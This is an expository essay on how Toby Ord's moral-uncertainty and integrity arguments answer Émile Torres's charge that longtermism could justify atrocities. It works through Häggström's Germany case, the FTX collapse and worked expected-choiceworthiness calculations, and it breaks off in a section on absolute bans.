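# Toby Ord on moral uncertainty, longtermism and harmful means

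## The objection: could an enormous future justify terrible acts?

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford and a founder of Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. His book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia. Ord puts this risk at about one in six over the coming century, including one in ten from superintelligent machines and one in a thousand from climate change.

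The book is a central text of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a key moral priority today. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The best-known longtermist philosophers worked at Oxford. They include Ord; Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002; and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who co-wrote the paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*.

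A thought experiment by Ord's teacher Derek Parfit shows why extinction in particular worries longtermists. As The New York Review of Books retells it, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the biggest moral gap between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was very much greater, because the death of the last one percent also ends the human future.

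Émile P. Torres, who published as Phil Torres until about 2022 and uses the pronoun "they", thinks this line of reasoning is dangerous because, if the future matters that much, almost any harm to people alive today could be justified. Torres once wrote a book defending longtermism, but turned against it around the end of 2019. In 2021 they published three attacks on it: a mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*; an essay for the magazine Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*; and a longer essay for the magazine Aeon. *The Precipice* appeared before all three, so any answer to Torres drawn from it is partly a reconstruction.

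### The argument, step by step

Moral theories differ on whether it can ever be right to use harmful means, such as killing, fraud or coercion, to bring about a good outcome. Consequentialism is the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters morally. Total utilitarianism is the consequentialist view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. On that view, a new happy life adds as much to the total as the same number of happy years added to an existing life.

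Most people who reject consequentialism believe in constraints, which are moral limits that can apply even when breaking them would make the outcome better. A surgeon who kills one healthy visitor and uses the organs to save five patients leaves more people alive, but a constraint against killing forbids it. Some philosophers treat constraints as absolute, while others think they may be broken when enough is at stake.

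At its strongest, Torres's objection runs like this:

1. The future may hold astronomical value, because an astronomical number of people could live in it.
2. An existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of that value, so it is incomparably worse than any disaster from which humanity could recover.
3. Even a tiny cut in the probability of existential catastrophe is therefore worth more than a great many present lives.
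4. One ought to do whatever has the best expected outcome (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability), and no constraint stands in the way.
5. So if killing, fraud or coercion would bring about such a cut, and nothing gentler would do as well, one ought to kill, defraud or coerce.

Longtermists have defended the first three steps in print. Torres seldom states the fourth separately, but without it the argument is only about what people should work on. In Current Affairs, Torres raises it as a question: if the end is a utopia of 10⁵⁸ simulated people, "would any means be off-limits?" Torres acknowledges there that some longtermists had begun to propose constraints, but contrasts them with Bostrom, who wanted to keep preemptive violence and global surveillance as options.

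The numbers behind the first step vary a great deal. These are the figures as Torres quotes them (10¹⁴ is a one followed by fourteen zeros):

| Future lives | Whose figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill | A deliberately low assumption |
| 10¹⁸ | Greaves and MacAskill | Biological and digital beings, on Earth alone |
| 10²³ | Bostrom | Biological humans, if people settle the Virgo Supercluster |
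| 10²⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill | The figure behind their estimate for spending on safe AI |
| 10⁴⁵ | Greaves and MacAskill | Digital beings, if people settle the Milky Way |
| 10⁵⁴ | Bostrom | Conscious beings, most of them in computer simulations |
| 10⁵⁸ | Bostrom, later | Conscious beings in computer simulations |

The third step is to multiply the number of future lives by the reduction in extinction risk. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come and a project lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸), it saves a million lives in expectation. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces extinction risk by this amount, and says their view would require them to flip a coin. Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, Greaves and MacAskill value every $100 spent on making superintelligent AI safe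 at a trillion lives saved. This figure is correct if $100 lowers the chance of losing the future by one in a trillion.

One reply is that the larger figures are science fiction. Haydn Belfield, who works on existential risk, takes roughly this view in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021). Belfield leaves out simulated minds and space settlement, and says that good policy could plausibly cut existential risk by 1 to 10 percent, so nobody needs to multiply huge numbers by tiny ones. This makes longtermism much less strange, but it doesn't weaken the third step. If 10¹⁴ people are to come, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a trillion expected lives, and a more credible benefit makes it harder to dismiss the worry about what someone might do to get it.

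The title of Torres's mini-book comes from the second step. Bostrom had written that even the worst catastrophes of history, including the Black Death and the world wars, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He also described a collapse of civilisation that humanity survives as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, objected to how Torres quoted this second remark. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021), Balwit pointed out that Bostrom's next sentence suggests regarding both kinds of disaster as unimaginably bad. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea* (2022) that the phrase "unimaginably bad" plays virtually no role in Bostrom's theory, whereas "existential risk" plays a large one. Torres seems right on this narrow point, because the argument requires only that one outcome be worse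 than the other, which is possible even if both are unimaginably bad.

Balwit's other complaint about quotation matters more. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but omits the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Greaves and MacAskill likewise work through total utilitarianism first and then ask what follows without it. Torres's defence was that they were criticising a view, whoever holds it. In the discussion of the mini-book, they called that view "Bostromism" and named total utilitarianism as one of its two main ingredients. That defence is fair, but it means the objection applies in full only to someone who accepts the fourth step.

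Torres also uses a case to isolate the role of the unborn in the argument. In *A Harmful Idea*, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will go off in exactly a thousand years and kill a million people. Suzy builds a technology that will prevent a million people from being born a thousand years from now. Torres stipulates that the same amount of wellbeing is lost in both cases. Torres grants that many moral theories would permit torturing Joey to stop the bomb, given perfect knowledge, which nobody has in practice. But torturing Suzy seems out of the question to Torres. A total utilitarian has no basic reason to treat the two differently. The objection therefore rests on two separate features of the theory, its lack of a constraint against harmful means and the equal weight it gives to people who may never exist, and a longtermist could reject either one.

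### The Germany case

The best-known illustration comes from Olle Häggström rather than Torres. Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, gave it in *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book about the dangers of future technology. In his example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and means to wipe out humanity with it. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and nobody knows who he is or exactly where. A president persuaded by Bostrom's argument might order a nuclear attack that kills everyone in Germany.

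The president's case for the attack depends entirely on counting future people. Germany has a little over 80 million people. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the attack would cause. Counting another 10¹⁴ future people raises the expected loss to 100 million, slightly more than the attack would kill. With 10¹⁸ future people, the expected loss is a trillion.

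Torres used the case in the mini-book and again in Aeon. AlexHT, commenting on Torres's announcement of the mini-book, took the point to be that a consequentialist at least considers terrible options, and found this unconvincing because considering an option is not choosing it. Another commenter, Tyle, read Torres as worried that longtermist reasoning could lead to endorsing genocide. Tyle's reading is better because the fifth step of the case is a verdict, not just an option to consider.

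The natural reply is that destroying Germany would itself endanger humanity, by provoking retaliation and breaking down whatever restrains nuclear states. According to AlexHT, Torres anticipated this reply and held that it misses the point. The reply is surely correct as a prediction, and no real president will ever face the choice without those side effects. But it makes the wrongness of killing 80 million people depend on a forecast, and most people don't think it does. Belfield instead answers that this is the classic objection to every form of consequentialism, and that other ethical views have to face such cases too. That is true, but the size of the future makes the problem worse, because few theories besides longtermist ones involve a stake so large that a one-in-a-million chance of losing it can outweigh a whole country.

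Häggström meant the case as a warning. In the book he says that he finds it hard to fault Bostrom's reasoning in the abstract, but is extremely uneasy about politicians taking it as a literal guide to policy. In *Phil Torres' article*, a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum thread about the Current Affairs essay, one commenter wrote that Häggström broadly agrees with longtermism and had offered the example as a way not to do it. Häggström confirmed this and added that Torres had repeatedly cited him so as to suggest he shared Torres's opposition to longtermism, and had shown no sympathy when he complained in 2020. Torres did tell Aeon's readers that Häggström "perplexingly" tends to speak well of longtermism. The case is therefore no evidence that longtermists favour such attacks, though it does show that someone who found the abstract argument persuasive could see what a politician who took it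 literally might do.

### Three charges

Torres makes three different accusations: that longtermism logically permits atrocity, that it will lead people to commit or excuse harm, and that it makes people neglect present suffering.

Much of the Current Affairs essay charges longtermism with neglecting present problems. Torres objects to Bostrom's advice not to "fritter" altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and argues that on longtermist reasoning a warming planet hardly matters so long as civilisation survives it. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, similarly complains that longtermism diverts attention from current misery. Balwit answers that longtermists are asking where the next dollar does the most good, not where all of society's money should go. She estimates yearly spending on longtermist causes at about $200 million,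 compared with about $60 billion on ice cream worldwide. Whoever is right, the dispute isn't about harmful means, because a donor who funds pandemic research instead of mosquito nets has killed nobody, and so a constraint against killing doesn't apply to the choice.

The logical charge depends entirely on whether the fourth step holds. The charge succeeds against total utilitarianism combined with the figures in the table, because that theory requires the atrocity in some circumstances. But longtermism as defined above does not commit anyone to total utilitarianism, and Ord, for example, bases the case for reducing existential risk on several moral foundations. Someone can consider a goal a key moral priority and still believe that some ways of pursuing it are wrong.

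The charge about real people requires only that someone with power believes the argument or finds it convenient. The mini-book's thesis, as AlexHT quotes it, is that longtermism could be disastrous if "powerful politicians or even lone actors" took its central claims seriously, and that it has "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". In *Against longtermism*, an October 2021 Aeon essay, Torres called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres renewed the attack in a 2023 Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Torres writes that longtermism, taken literally, could "justify" a wide range of extreme actions, and that they now prefer the word "TESCREALism", an acronym for a family of ideologies from transhumanism to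 longtermism.

Peter Singer, the best-known living utilitarian, shares the worry. In a passage that Torres quotes, Singer credits Torres with showing that longtermism can make present problems seem almost insignificant while providing "a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve humanity's odds of survival. Singer is unlikely to be objecting to consequentialism itself, so his agreement suggests that one can fear longtermism's effects without rejecting the moral theory behind it.

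The Current Affairs essay names nobody who has killed or coerced anyone in longtermism's name. The closest it comes is reporting that longtermists intimidated their critics, including three colleagues who, Torres says, dropped joint work under pressure. Several effective altruists in the forum thread said these reports didn't match their experience. Balwit points to the longtermists she knows, many of whom give to charity or avoid meat out of concern for animals, and to the organisations that publish warnings against doing harm for good ends. She concedes that it is an open question whether longtermism lends itself to atrocity more than other ideologies do. The good character of today's longtermists is also weak evidence about the people Torres fears, who might adopt the view later.

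One commenter in the forum thread, who generally agrees with longtermism, thought careless wording was adding to the danger. The commenter cited Greaves and MacAskill's statement that, when evaluating actions, one can often simply ignore all effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. Another reader replied that the updated version of their paper no longer contained this sentence.

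## Ord's answer in The Precipice: many moral reasons, and integrity

Torres's argument relies on a moral theory in which only outcomes count. Ord wrote chapter 2 of The Precipice, which makes his moral case, so that it wouldn't depend on any one theory. His five reasons for preventing an existential catastrophe concern people alive now, future people, past generations, humanity's character, and humanity's place in the universe. He finds the reasons about present and future people the most convincing, and the future is his own main motive for working on the subject. But he thinks people who disagree with him about ethics can reach the same conclusion for other reasons.

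### Five reasons to prevent catastrophe

Ord's reason based on present people relies on little more than common-sense morality. If a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic killed everyone this century, seven billion people would die early, many of them from hunger, burns or disease. "[T]here is already a strong moral case just from the immediate effects," Ord writes in *The Precipice*, so a reader can reject longtermism and still want to reduce existential risk. But the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. In that case others will outlive them, and the deaths alone don't explain why that matters so much.

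Ord's reason about future people is the closest of the five to consequentialism, and it is the one that involves the astronomical numbers. He argues that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives, just as his wife's illness would matter as much to him if she were in Kenya as if she were at home in Oxford. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. Ord replies that if we did this with wellbeing, we would have to prefer sparing one person a headache a million years from now to sparing a billion people terrible suffering a million years after that.

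Ord's argument from the past draws on Edmund Burke, the conservative thinker who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Ord once apologised to his parents for being unable to do for them what they had done for him, and they answered that children pass it on instead. In the same way, the living may owe it to earlier generations to hand on what they built. This appeal to duty has something in common with deontology, the family of theories on which morality consists of duties and rules, not only good results. Ord adds that humanity has wrongs to put right, among them persecution, stolen land and genocide, and that extinction would end any chance of making amends. Someone who reasons this way doesn't regard past atrocities as ripples, but might not rule out a new one to prevent extinction.

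The reason about character comes from virtue ethics, the Aristotelian tradition that begins with what a good person is like. Ord applies it to humanity as a whole, which he compares to an adolescent with new powers and little foresight. He considers it imprudent for humanity to ignore a risk to its entire future, impatient to favour one generation over all later ones, and undisciplined to know that the future matters without acting on it. He calls the corresponding strengths "civilisational virtues".

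His last reason, cosmic significance, belongs to no established school of ethics. Scientists including Carl Sagan and Martin Rees have argued that if humans are alone in the universe, their survival matters on a cosmic scale. They might be the only beings who can tell right from wrong, or who can understand the universe. Unlike Ord's other reasons, this one depends on whether humans are alone, which nobody knows.

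These reasons differ in kind, and Ord accepts that they also imply different sizes of problem. But he claims wide agreement even within population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist. On some views in that field, it doesn't matter whether future people come into being. Ord replies that on nearly all of these views, it still matters to spare future people an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and that most things that threaten extinction threaten collapse too.

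Michael Aird, in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, shares Ord's priorities but doubts this reply. If only the quality of future lives counts, not their number, then much less is at stake, and nearer-term causes such as animal welfare might take priority. People in a collapsed civilisation might also have lives worth living, in which case on some views there would be little to prevent. Aird also suspects that a collapse would seldom last, because humanity would either recover or die out within some thousands of years.

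Aird's point about the stakes also bears on Torres's objection. Someone who wants to prevent extinction for Burke's reasons doesn't rely on the calculation that seems to justify killing, which multiplies 10⁵⁴ future lives by a tiny probability. But that person also has less reason than Ord to put existential risk ahead of global poverty, because the huge number of future lives supports both that priority and the worry about what people might do for its sake.

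### Keeping the option open

Ord admits that he could be wrong about how much we owe to future people, but he argues that we should still act to protect humanity. If our duty to future people turns out to be weak, heavy investment in protection will have wasted resources that could have gone to other great causes. Neglecting a real duty would cause a far greater loss, which nobody could reverse.

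He extends this to pessimists, who expect the future to contain more harm than good. They too should want to avoid some existential catastrophes, such as permanent totalitarian rule, and to find out whether their pessimism is correct, which would take much more knowledge than anyone has now. Ord expects our descendants to know more and to choose more wisely, so he thinks the best policy is to keep humanity going until they can judge.

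A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agreed that a decent range of moral views supports reducing existential risk but thought Ord had left out important ones. Ord appeals to a debt to the past, which is only one narrow kind of duty. A much more standard deontological principle holds that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If we deflect an asteroid that would have killed everyone, we are in a way causally responsible for all the lives that follow, including some that are not worth living. If we let it hit, we don't have that kind of responsibility for the result. The reviewer claims that someone who holds this principle might think it wrong to deflect the asteroid, or might think it permissible but less important than Ord does. Few people would really let the asteroid hit, but the example shows that a theory of duties need not support Ord's goal as strongly as the duty he chose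 suggests.

The review's other main example is the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one isn't good. On this view, preventing extinction allows a great many bad lives, and the good lives don't count in favour of it. Defenders of the asymmetry could even support a peaceful extinction, for instance through coordinated worldwide sterilisation.

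The reviewer attributes two rejoinders to Ord. One is that humanity should survive so that our descendants can travel through space and relieve the suffering of alien life. The reviewer answers that this would mean bringing miserable people into existence as a means of helping aliens who may not exist. Moderate deontology permits causing suffering if that is the only way to prevent far more of it, but here there is only a chance of preventing any. This is the part of the review closest to Torres's worry about harmful means.

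Ord's other reply is that we should keep our options open, because we can't be certain that the asymmetry is true. If we die out and it is false, we will have thrown away a wonderful future. If we survive and become convinced that it is true, we can still choose a peaceful extinction. The reviewer objects that survival can also close off options, since humanity might become trapped in a terrible state, such as centuries of misery for everyone. The reviewer concludes that it is unclear whether uncertainty about the asymmetry gives us a strong enough reason to avoid extinction.

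Part of this objection fits Ord's view, because he also wants to prevent a permanent dystopia. But the reviewer also imagines a future in which trillions of people in each century live wonderful lives and one person lives a miserable one. Hardly anyone would call that a dystopia, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of misery might still consider it extremely bad. Ord's policy of survival makes such a future more likely.

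### Agreement about ends, not means

Even if every school of ethics agreed that humanity must avoid extinction, they would still disagree about what anyone may do to prevent it. A utilitarian and a believer in constraints both want the surgeon's five patients to live, but only the utilitarian's theory could require the surgeon to kill the visitor.

Ord doesn't take up that disagreement in chapter 2. From his definition of existential catastrophe to his discussion of uncertainty, he asks how much it matters to protect humanity, and he never mentions constraints against killing, fraud or coercion. His notes 50 to 52, where he answers people who doubt the value of survival, concern the same question. He comes closest to constraints when he mentions philosophers who think we should protect and cherish valuable things instead of trying to produce more of them. Their view departs from consequentialism,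 but it concerns what is worth saving and doesn't address how far anyone may go to save it.

A reader who accepts all five of Ord's reasons can still either accept or reject the fourth step of Torres's argument, that one ought to do whatever has the best expected outcome. The chapter gives a total utilitarian no reason to refrain from a harmful act that has the best expected outcome. Elsewhere, Ord does apply moral uncertainty to the choice of acts, by hedging between theories that disagree about them, but that argument is separate from his argument for keeping humanity's options open.

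### "Don't act without integrity"

Later in the book Ord does discuss means, in a list of advice for people who want to help. He warns them against exaggerating the risks and against being fanatical or tribal. By fanaticism he seems to mean mostly bad manners, such as boring people with talk about existential risk or badgering them to drop causes they care about. He also warns them against acting without integrity, and this is the advice that bears directly on Torres's objection.

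Ord repeated this passage in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He had written that when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act, people feel licensed "to do whatever it takes to succeed". He told readers never to give in to that temptation, because one person without integrity "could stain the whole cause and damage everything we hope to achieve".

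This describes the danger that Torres would write about a year later, and Ord's instruction has no exceptions. But the reason he gives for it is only that such acts would harm the cause, which leaves out the people who would be killed or cheated. Someone who felt sure of never being found out could decide that the reason didn't apply. So could someone who believed that a single crime would make humanity safe for good, since the cause would then have little left to achieve. The passage contains no argument for a constraint, though Ord may also think such acts are wrong for other reasons. He was writing a short piece of practical advice, and people often give the reason they expect to persuade their audience.

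### Integrity after FTX

Ord gave the interview to 80,000 Hours seven months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, and before the trial. Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away, as part of effective altruism. He also controlled a trading firm, Alameda, whose trades appeared to have been backed by money that FTX's customers had deposited for safekeeping. Ord said that taking the deposits would have been illegal and, he thought, immoral even if it had saved the company.

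That goes further than the passage in the book, because a successful and undetected rescue might not have stained anything. Ord also said in the interview that he doesn't consider himself a utilitarian. When he was developing the ideas behind effective altruism, he wanted to allow for the possibility that some acts, such as killing, are wrong however good their consequences. People could accept his case for giving to charity without settling this question, because donors don't have to kill, lie or steal to give.

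Much of the interview, though, is about why even a committed consequentialist should behave well. Ord argues, among other things, against trying to squeeze out the last bit of good. Given a choice between saving one life, 99 lives or 100 lives, the most important thing is to avoid saving only one. People often start to damage other things of value and disregard other people's moral views in going from 99 to 100, so it is better to stop a little short and remain someone others can work with. This is good advice for a donor or a founder, but it helps less with the president in Häggström's example, who is told that the attack on Germany protects almost everything of value, so that holding back would seem like saving one life instead of 100.

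Ord's more general argument is global consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts, rules, motives and character all by their consequences. He wrote his doctoral thesis on it, under Parfit. The view distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines which act is right, from a decision procedure, which is how a person chooses. A naive utilitarian uses the criterion as a decision procedure, so he tries to calculate the results of every option and picks the one with the highest total. Ord compares this to someone who wonders every morning which breakfast cereal would bring the most happiness, and whether chewing more slowly would help. That person will probably end up less happy than someone who just eats breakfast.

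Calculation works even worse when other people's interests are at stake, because people are biased in their own favour. You might take a friend's nice possession after persuading yourself that it would create more happiness in your house. A global consequentialist therefore compares whole ways of deciding. People who consider fraud whenever it seems likely to do good will misjudge many cases. Refusing to consider it avoids those mistakes but misses the rare case in which fraud would have helped. If people who refuse do more good over a lifetime, one ought to be that kind of person. Ord says that a utilitarian should be happy to decide like a Kantian, by strict principle, if doing so turned out to produce the best results.

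This is a serious answer to the fear that longtermists with power will talk themselves into terrible acts, but a much weaker one to the charge that their theory permits such acts. In the rare case where fraud or killing would have the best outcome, it is still the right act according to global consequentialism, even though a person with the best character wouldn't do it. Ord grants that deontologists have not accepted his attempt to fit their tradition into global consequentialism. They can object that he has found the right virtues for the wrong reason, and he thinks that objection wouldn't be unreasonable.

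Effective altruists pay close attention to the choice of charity or career because some options may do thousands of times more good than others. Nobody is a thousand times more virtuous than anyone else, but Ord suggests that character multiplies whatever impact a person has, usually by a number between about −1 and +1, or perhaps by as much as 3 for someone exceptionally virtuous. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, guessed that a typical value might be 0.3 or 0.4.

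Two hypothetical founders plan to give away everything they earn. One has a company that makes $1 million, and the other has a company that makes $1 billion. If each has a character of 0.4, they do $400,000 and $400 million worth of good. At −0.2, they do $200,000 and $200 million worth of harm. Making the bad founder a thousand times more successful makes the world worse, while raising the billionaire's character from −0.2 to 0.4 is worth $600 million. The numbers are only illustrative, and neither man offered a way to measure them. But the sign of the multiplier matters most, and it gives a movement that seeks out high-impact people a reason to check their character before helping them.

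Wiblin doubted that warnings about integrity reach the people who most need them. Ord agreed this was hard, and suggested that other people should refuse to follow or promote anyone whose integrity they doubt, without waiting for the proof a court would need. He admitted he had felt a little uneasy about Bankman-Fried. He had thought Bankman-Fried would cut corners, but not that he would rob people of their savings.

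Ord said he didn't know why Bankman-Fried did it, and that very few people knew. He noted that Bankman-Fried's parents had raised him on utilitarianism before he had heard of effective altruism. He thought the link to longtermism was weaker still, because Bankman-Fried cared about factory farming, which could absorb almost any amount of money and so gave him enough reason to take big risks. Ord thought effective altruists had played some part by encouraging him and improving his reputation by association. But he also found it plausible that pride, shame and error explained most of what happened, since the bets looked bad even by utilitarian standards. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, but the verdict did not establish his motives.

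Ord worried in particular that Bankman-Fried had been a naive utilitarian who knew of the warnings against calculating everything but took them for good public relations. If so, the way the warnings were put may have been part of the problem, because a reader who is told that integrity matters because its absence would damage the cause's reputation can easily conclude that what matters is protecting that reputation.

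## Does moral uncertainty still forbid harm when the stakes are vast?

Apart from concerns about reputation, Ord also refuses to do terrible things because of moral uncertainty. Nobody knows which moral theory is correct, and he thinks a careful person takes this into account when deciding what to do. Ord had worked on this problem for years before FTX collapsed, and in the 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours he used it to explain why he wouldn't follow utilitarianism to its most shocking conclusions.

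### Ord's hedging argument

Ord's first example is the transplant surgeon who could kill one patient to save five others. Utilitarians usually answer that bad side effects would make the killing a mistake. Ord asks what follows if utilitarianism does imply, in a case like this, that you should kill, and you can't see a good reason not to. His more extreme example is killing a million people to save a million and one. A utilitarian might count that as a gain of one life, the same as an ordinary rescue of one person, but it would be "absolutely terrible" according to every other theory.

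His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows which moral theory is right. Even someone who finds utilitarianism convincing should therefore give other theories some credence, meaning a degree of confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Utilitarianism deserves the least trust in the cases where its recommendations are most shocking.
3. In those same cases, the other plausible theories condemn the act as deeply wrong, so anyone who goes ahead and is mistaken about utilitarianism has probably done something terrible.
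4. Holding back risks much less, so one should hold back.

Ord's examples make it easy to accept his implicit claim that holding back risks much less. Refusing to kill the million means a net loss of one life, and refusing to kill the patient means a net loss of four. Torres's objection is about cases where, according to total utilitarianism, holding back risks almost everything of value.

Ord recognises that distrusting a theory wherever it shocks people also has a drawback. The theory may be wrong, but the shock may instead come from prejudice. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, argued in the eighteenth century for decriminalising homosexuality, and anyone who ignored utilitarians whenever they were shocking would have ignored him. Hedging handles this example fairly well, because Bentham's reform had no victims, so being wrong about it would have done far less damage than being wrong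 about killing a million people.

Ord says thinking this way came as a relief. He used to feel that if he found utilitarianism a pretty good theory, he had to do what it required, even when he felt he shouldn't. But he leaves "up for debate" how a person should combine the theories. The simplest method is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible, and he says most people who have studied the question reject it in favour of some kind of compromise. He also grants that people are less sure about constraints in very extreme cases, such as killing one person to stop a terrorist from killing a whole city, and the cases that worry Torres are even more extreme.

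### Stopping short of the maximum

Ord's advice to settle for saving 99 lives instead of 100 rests on a general argument against over-optimisation. Someone who takes up running soon gets faster, and probably fitter and happier too. After the easy improvements, she has to sacrifice more for each further second, until she is giving up her relationships and her career for a slightly better time. Hospitals with a target for waiting times can have the same problem if staff start rushing patients and giving them worse care. The worst damage comes at the end because people leave the options that harm everything else until last. A person can follow Ord's advice without knowing exactly what her moral theory has left out.

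A person who is certain that only happiness matters doesn't believe her theory has left anything out. Ord's answer to her is moral trade, in which people with different moral views make a deal that both consider an improvement. A lapsed vegetarian who cares about global poverty might give up meat again if a friend who cares about factory farming donates to a poverty charity. Two people about to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun rights could instead give the $2,000 to a charity they both like. Someone who disregards other people's values to produce a last bit of happiness makes herself a bad partner for such deals.

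Ord admits that moral trade is hard to arrange, since each side has to know that the other wouldn't have done its part anyway. A more basic problem is that cooperation gives a utilitarian a reason to respect other people's constraints only while their goodwill is worth more to her than what she could gain by breaking them. If she is certain that one killing would secure 10¹⁸ future lives, nobody can offer her anything comparable, so moral trade gives the least reason for restraint to the kind of person Torres fears most.

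### The Germany case in numbers

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a precise way of combining theories. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. Their default rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which for an option A is

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

Here C(T₁) is one's credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. The formula works only if the theories share a scale, so that one can compare how bad it is to lose a life according to one theory with how bad it is to violate a right according to another.

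Häggström's president, who could destroy Germany to stop a lunatic's doomsday weapon, makes a good test. The calculation below is an illustration with invented credences, and none of these philosophers made it. Suppose the president has a credence of 0.1 in total utilitarianism and 0.9 in a rights view. According to the rights view, killing a person is as bad as losing k lives in some other way, and people who may never exist don't count. The strike kills 80 million people and removes a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. (The expected lives saved among people now alive are too few to affect the result.) If N people are still to come, then

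EC(strike) = 0.1 × (N ÷ 1,000,000 − 80 million) − 0.9 × k × 80 million

Doing nothing scores zero. The formula therefore forbids the strike if k is greater than (N ÷ 1,000,000 − 80 million) ÷ 720 million.

| Future lives (N) | Future lives the strike saves in expectation | The formula forbids the strike if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 100 million | about 0.03 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 trillion | about 1,400 |
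| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | about 1.4 billion |

With 10¹⁴ future lives, total utilitarianism alone would narrowly favour the strike, but hedging easily rules it out, because any genuine rights view gives k a value of at least 1. With 10¹⁸, hedging rules it out only if the president thinks killing one person is as bad as letting about 1,400 die. Many people believe in a constraint that strong. With 10²⁴, killing one person has to be as bad as letting more than a sixth of the world's population die, and few people who think a constraint can ever give way would set the limit that high.

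The formula forbids harm much more easily in Ord's own examples. If the credences are the same and existing people's lives count on both views, it forbids killing a million people to save a million and one once k is slightly above 1, and it forbids the surgeon's act once k exceeds about 5.4.

Having less confidence in utilitarianism makes little difference at the top of the table. If k is 1,000 and 10²⁴ people are to come, the president's credence in total utilitarianism must fall below about one in 12 million before the formula forbids the strike.

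The advice about over-optimisation works better, but only up to a point. Suppose a police operation would remove 99 percent of the risk without killing anyone. The strike's only advantage is then that it would also remove the last one percent. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the formula now favours the police operation if k exceeds about 14, a much lower threshold than before. With 10²⁴, k still has to exceed 14 million, because one percent of so many lives is a vast number.

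### How the total view takes over

The Germany calculation comes out this way because one theory claims that vastly more is at stake than the other does. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, studied a similar effect in population ethics. They compared the total view, which is total utilitarianism's standard for how good an outcome is, with rivals such as the average view and views that count only people who already exist. They then ranked outcomes by their expected value across all these views. As the number of possible people grows, the ranking ends up agreeing with the total view, however little credence one gives it, so long as the credence isn't zero. (Strictly, it may agree with a close relative of the total view on which a new life must be better than some minimum level to add value.)

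One of their examples uses fairly modest numbers. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and the present generation could cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone alive gave up 0.1 percent of their lifetime wellbeing. The sacrifice would total seven million lives' worth of wellbeing, while the lower risk would be worth 700 million lives in expectation. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on a view that counts only existing people, so a credence of about one percent in the total view is enough to decide in favour of the sacrifice. In another of their examples, about settling other planets, the ratio is a hundred million to one.

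Greaves and Ord's argument concerns how good outcomes are. They say that the total view, as they use the term, doesn't settle whether one should maximise the good or do so only within constraints. A person who is sure that killing innocent people is always wrong can accept their whole argument and still refuse to bomb Germany. Someone whose constraint gives way when enough is at stake has a weaker basis for refusing, because if she ranks outcomes as they suggest, even a small credence in the total view can lead her to conclude that enough is at stake.

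Greaves and Ord also consider whether their result discredits the method that produced it. They agree that a tiny credence in the goodness of setting cats on fire for fun shouldn't control anyone's decisions. They consider their own examples more like buying home insurance, because the total view is too plausible to deserve a credence below about one percent and because it overrides only fairly mild preferences in these examples. The second reason doesn't apply to a nuclear attack on Germany, but the first still does. They concede that it isn't unreasonable to reject the method because of such results. Anyone who wants to use Ord's hedging argument against atrocities has an extra motive to reject it.

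### Absolute bans and majority votes

An absolute ban on killing seems to solve the president's problem. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad according to some theory, any credence above zero in that theory gives the strike an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, which no finite number of future lives can outweigh.

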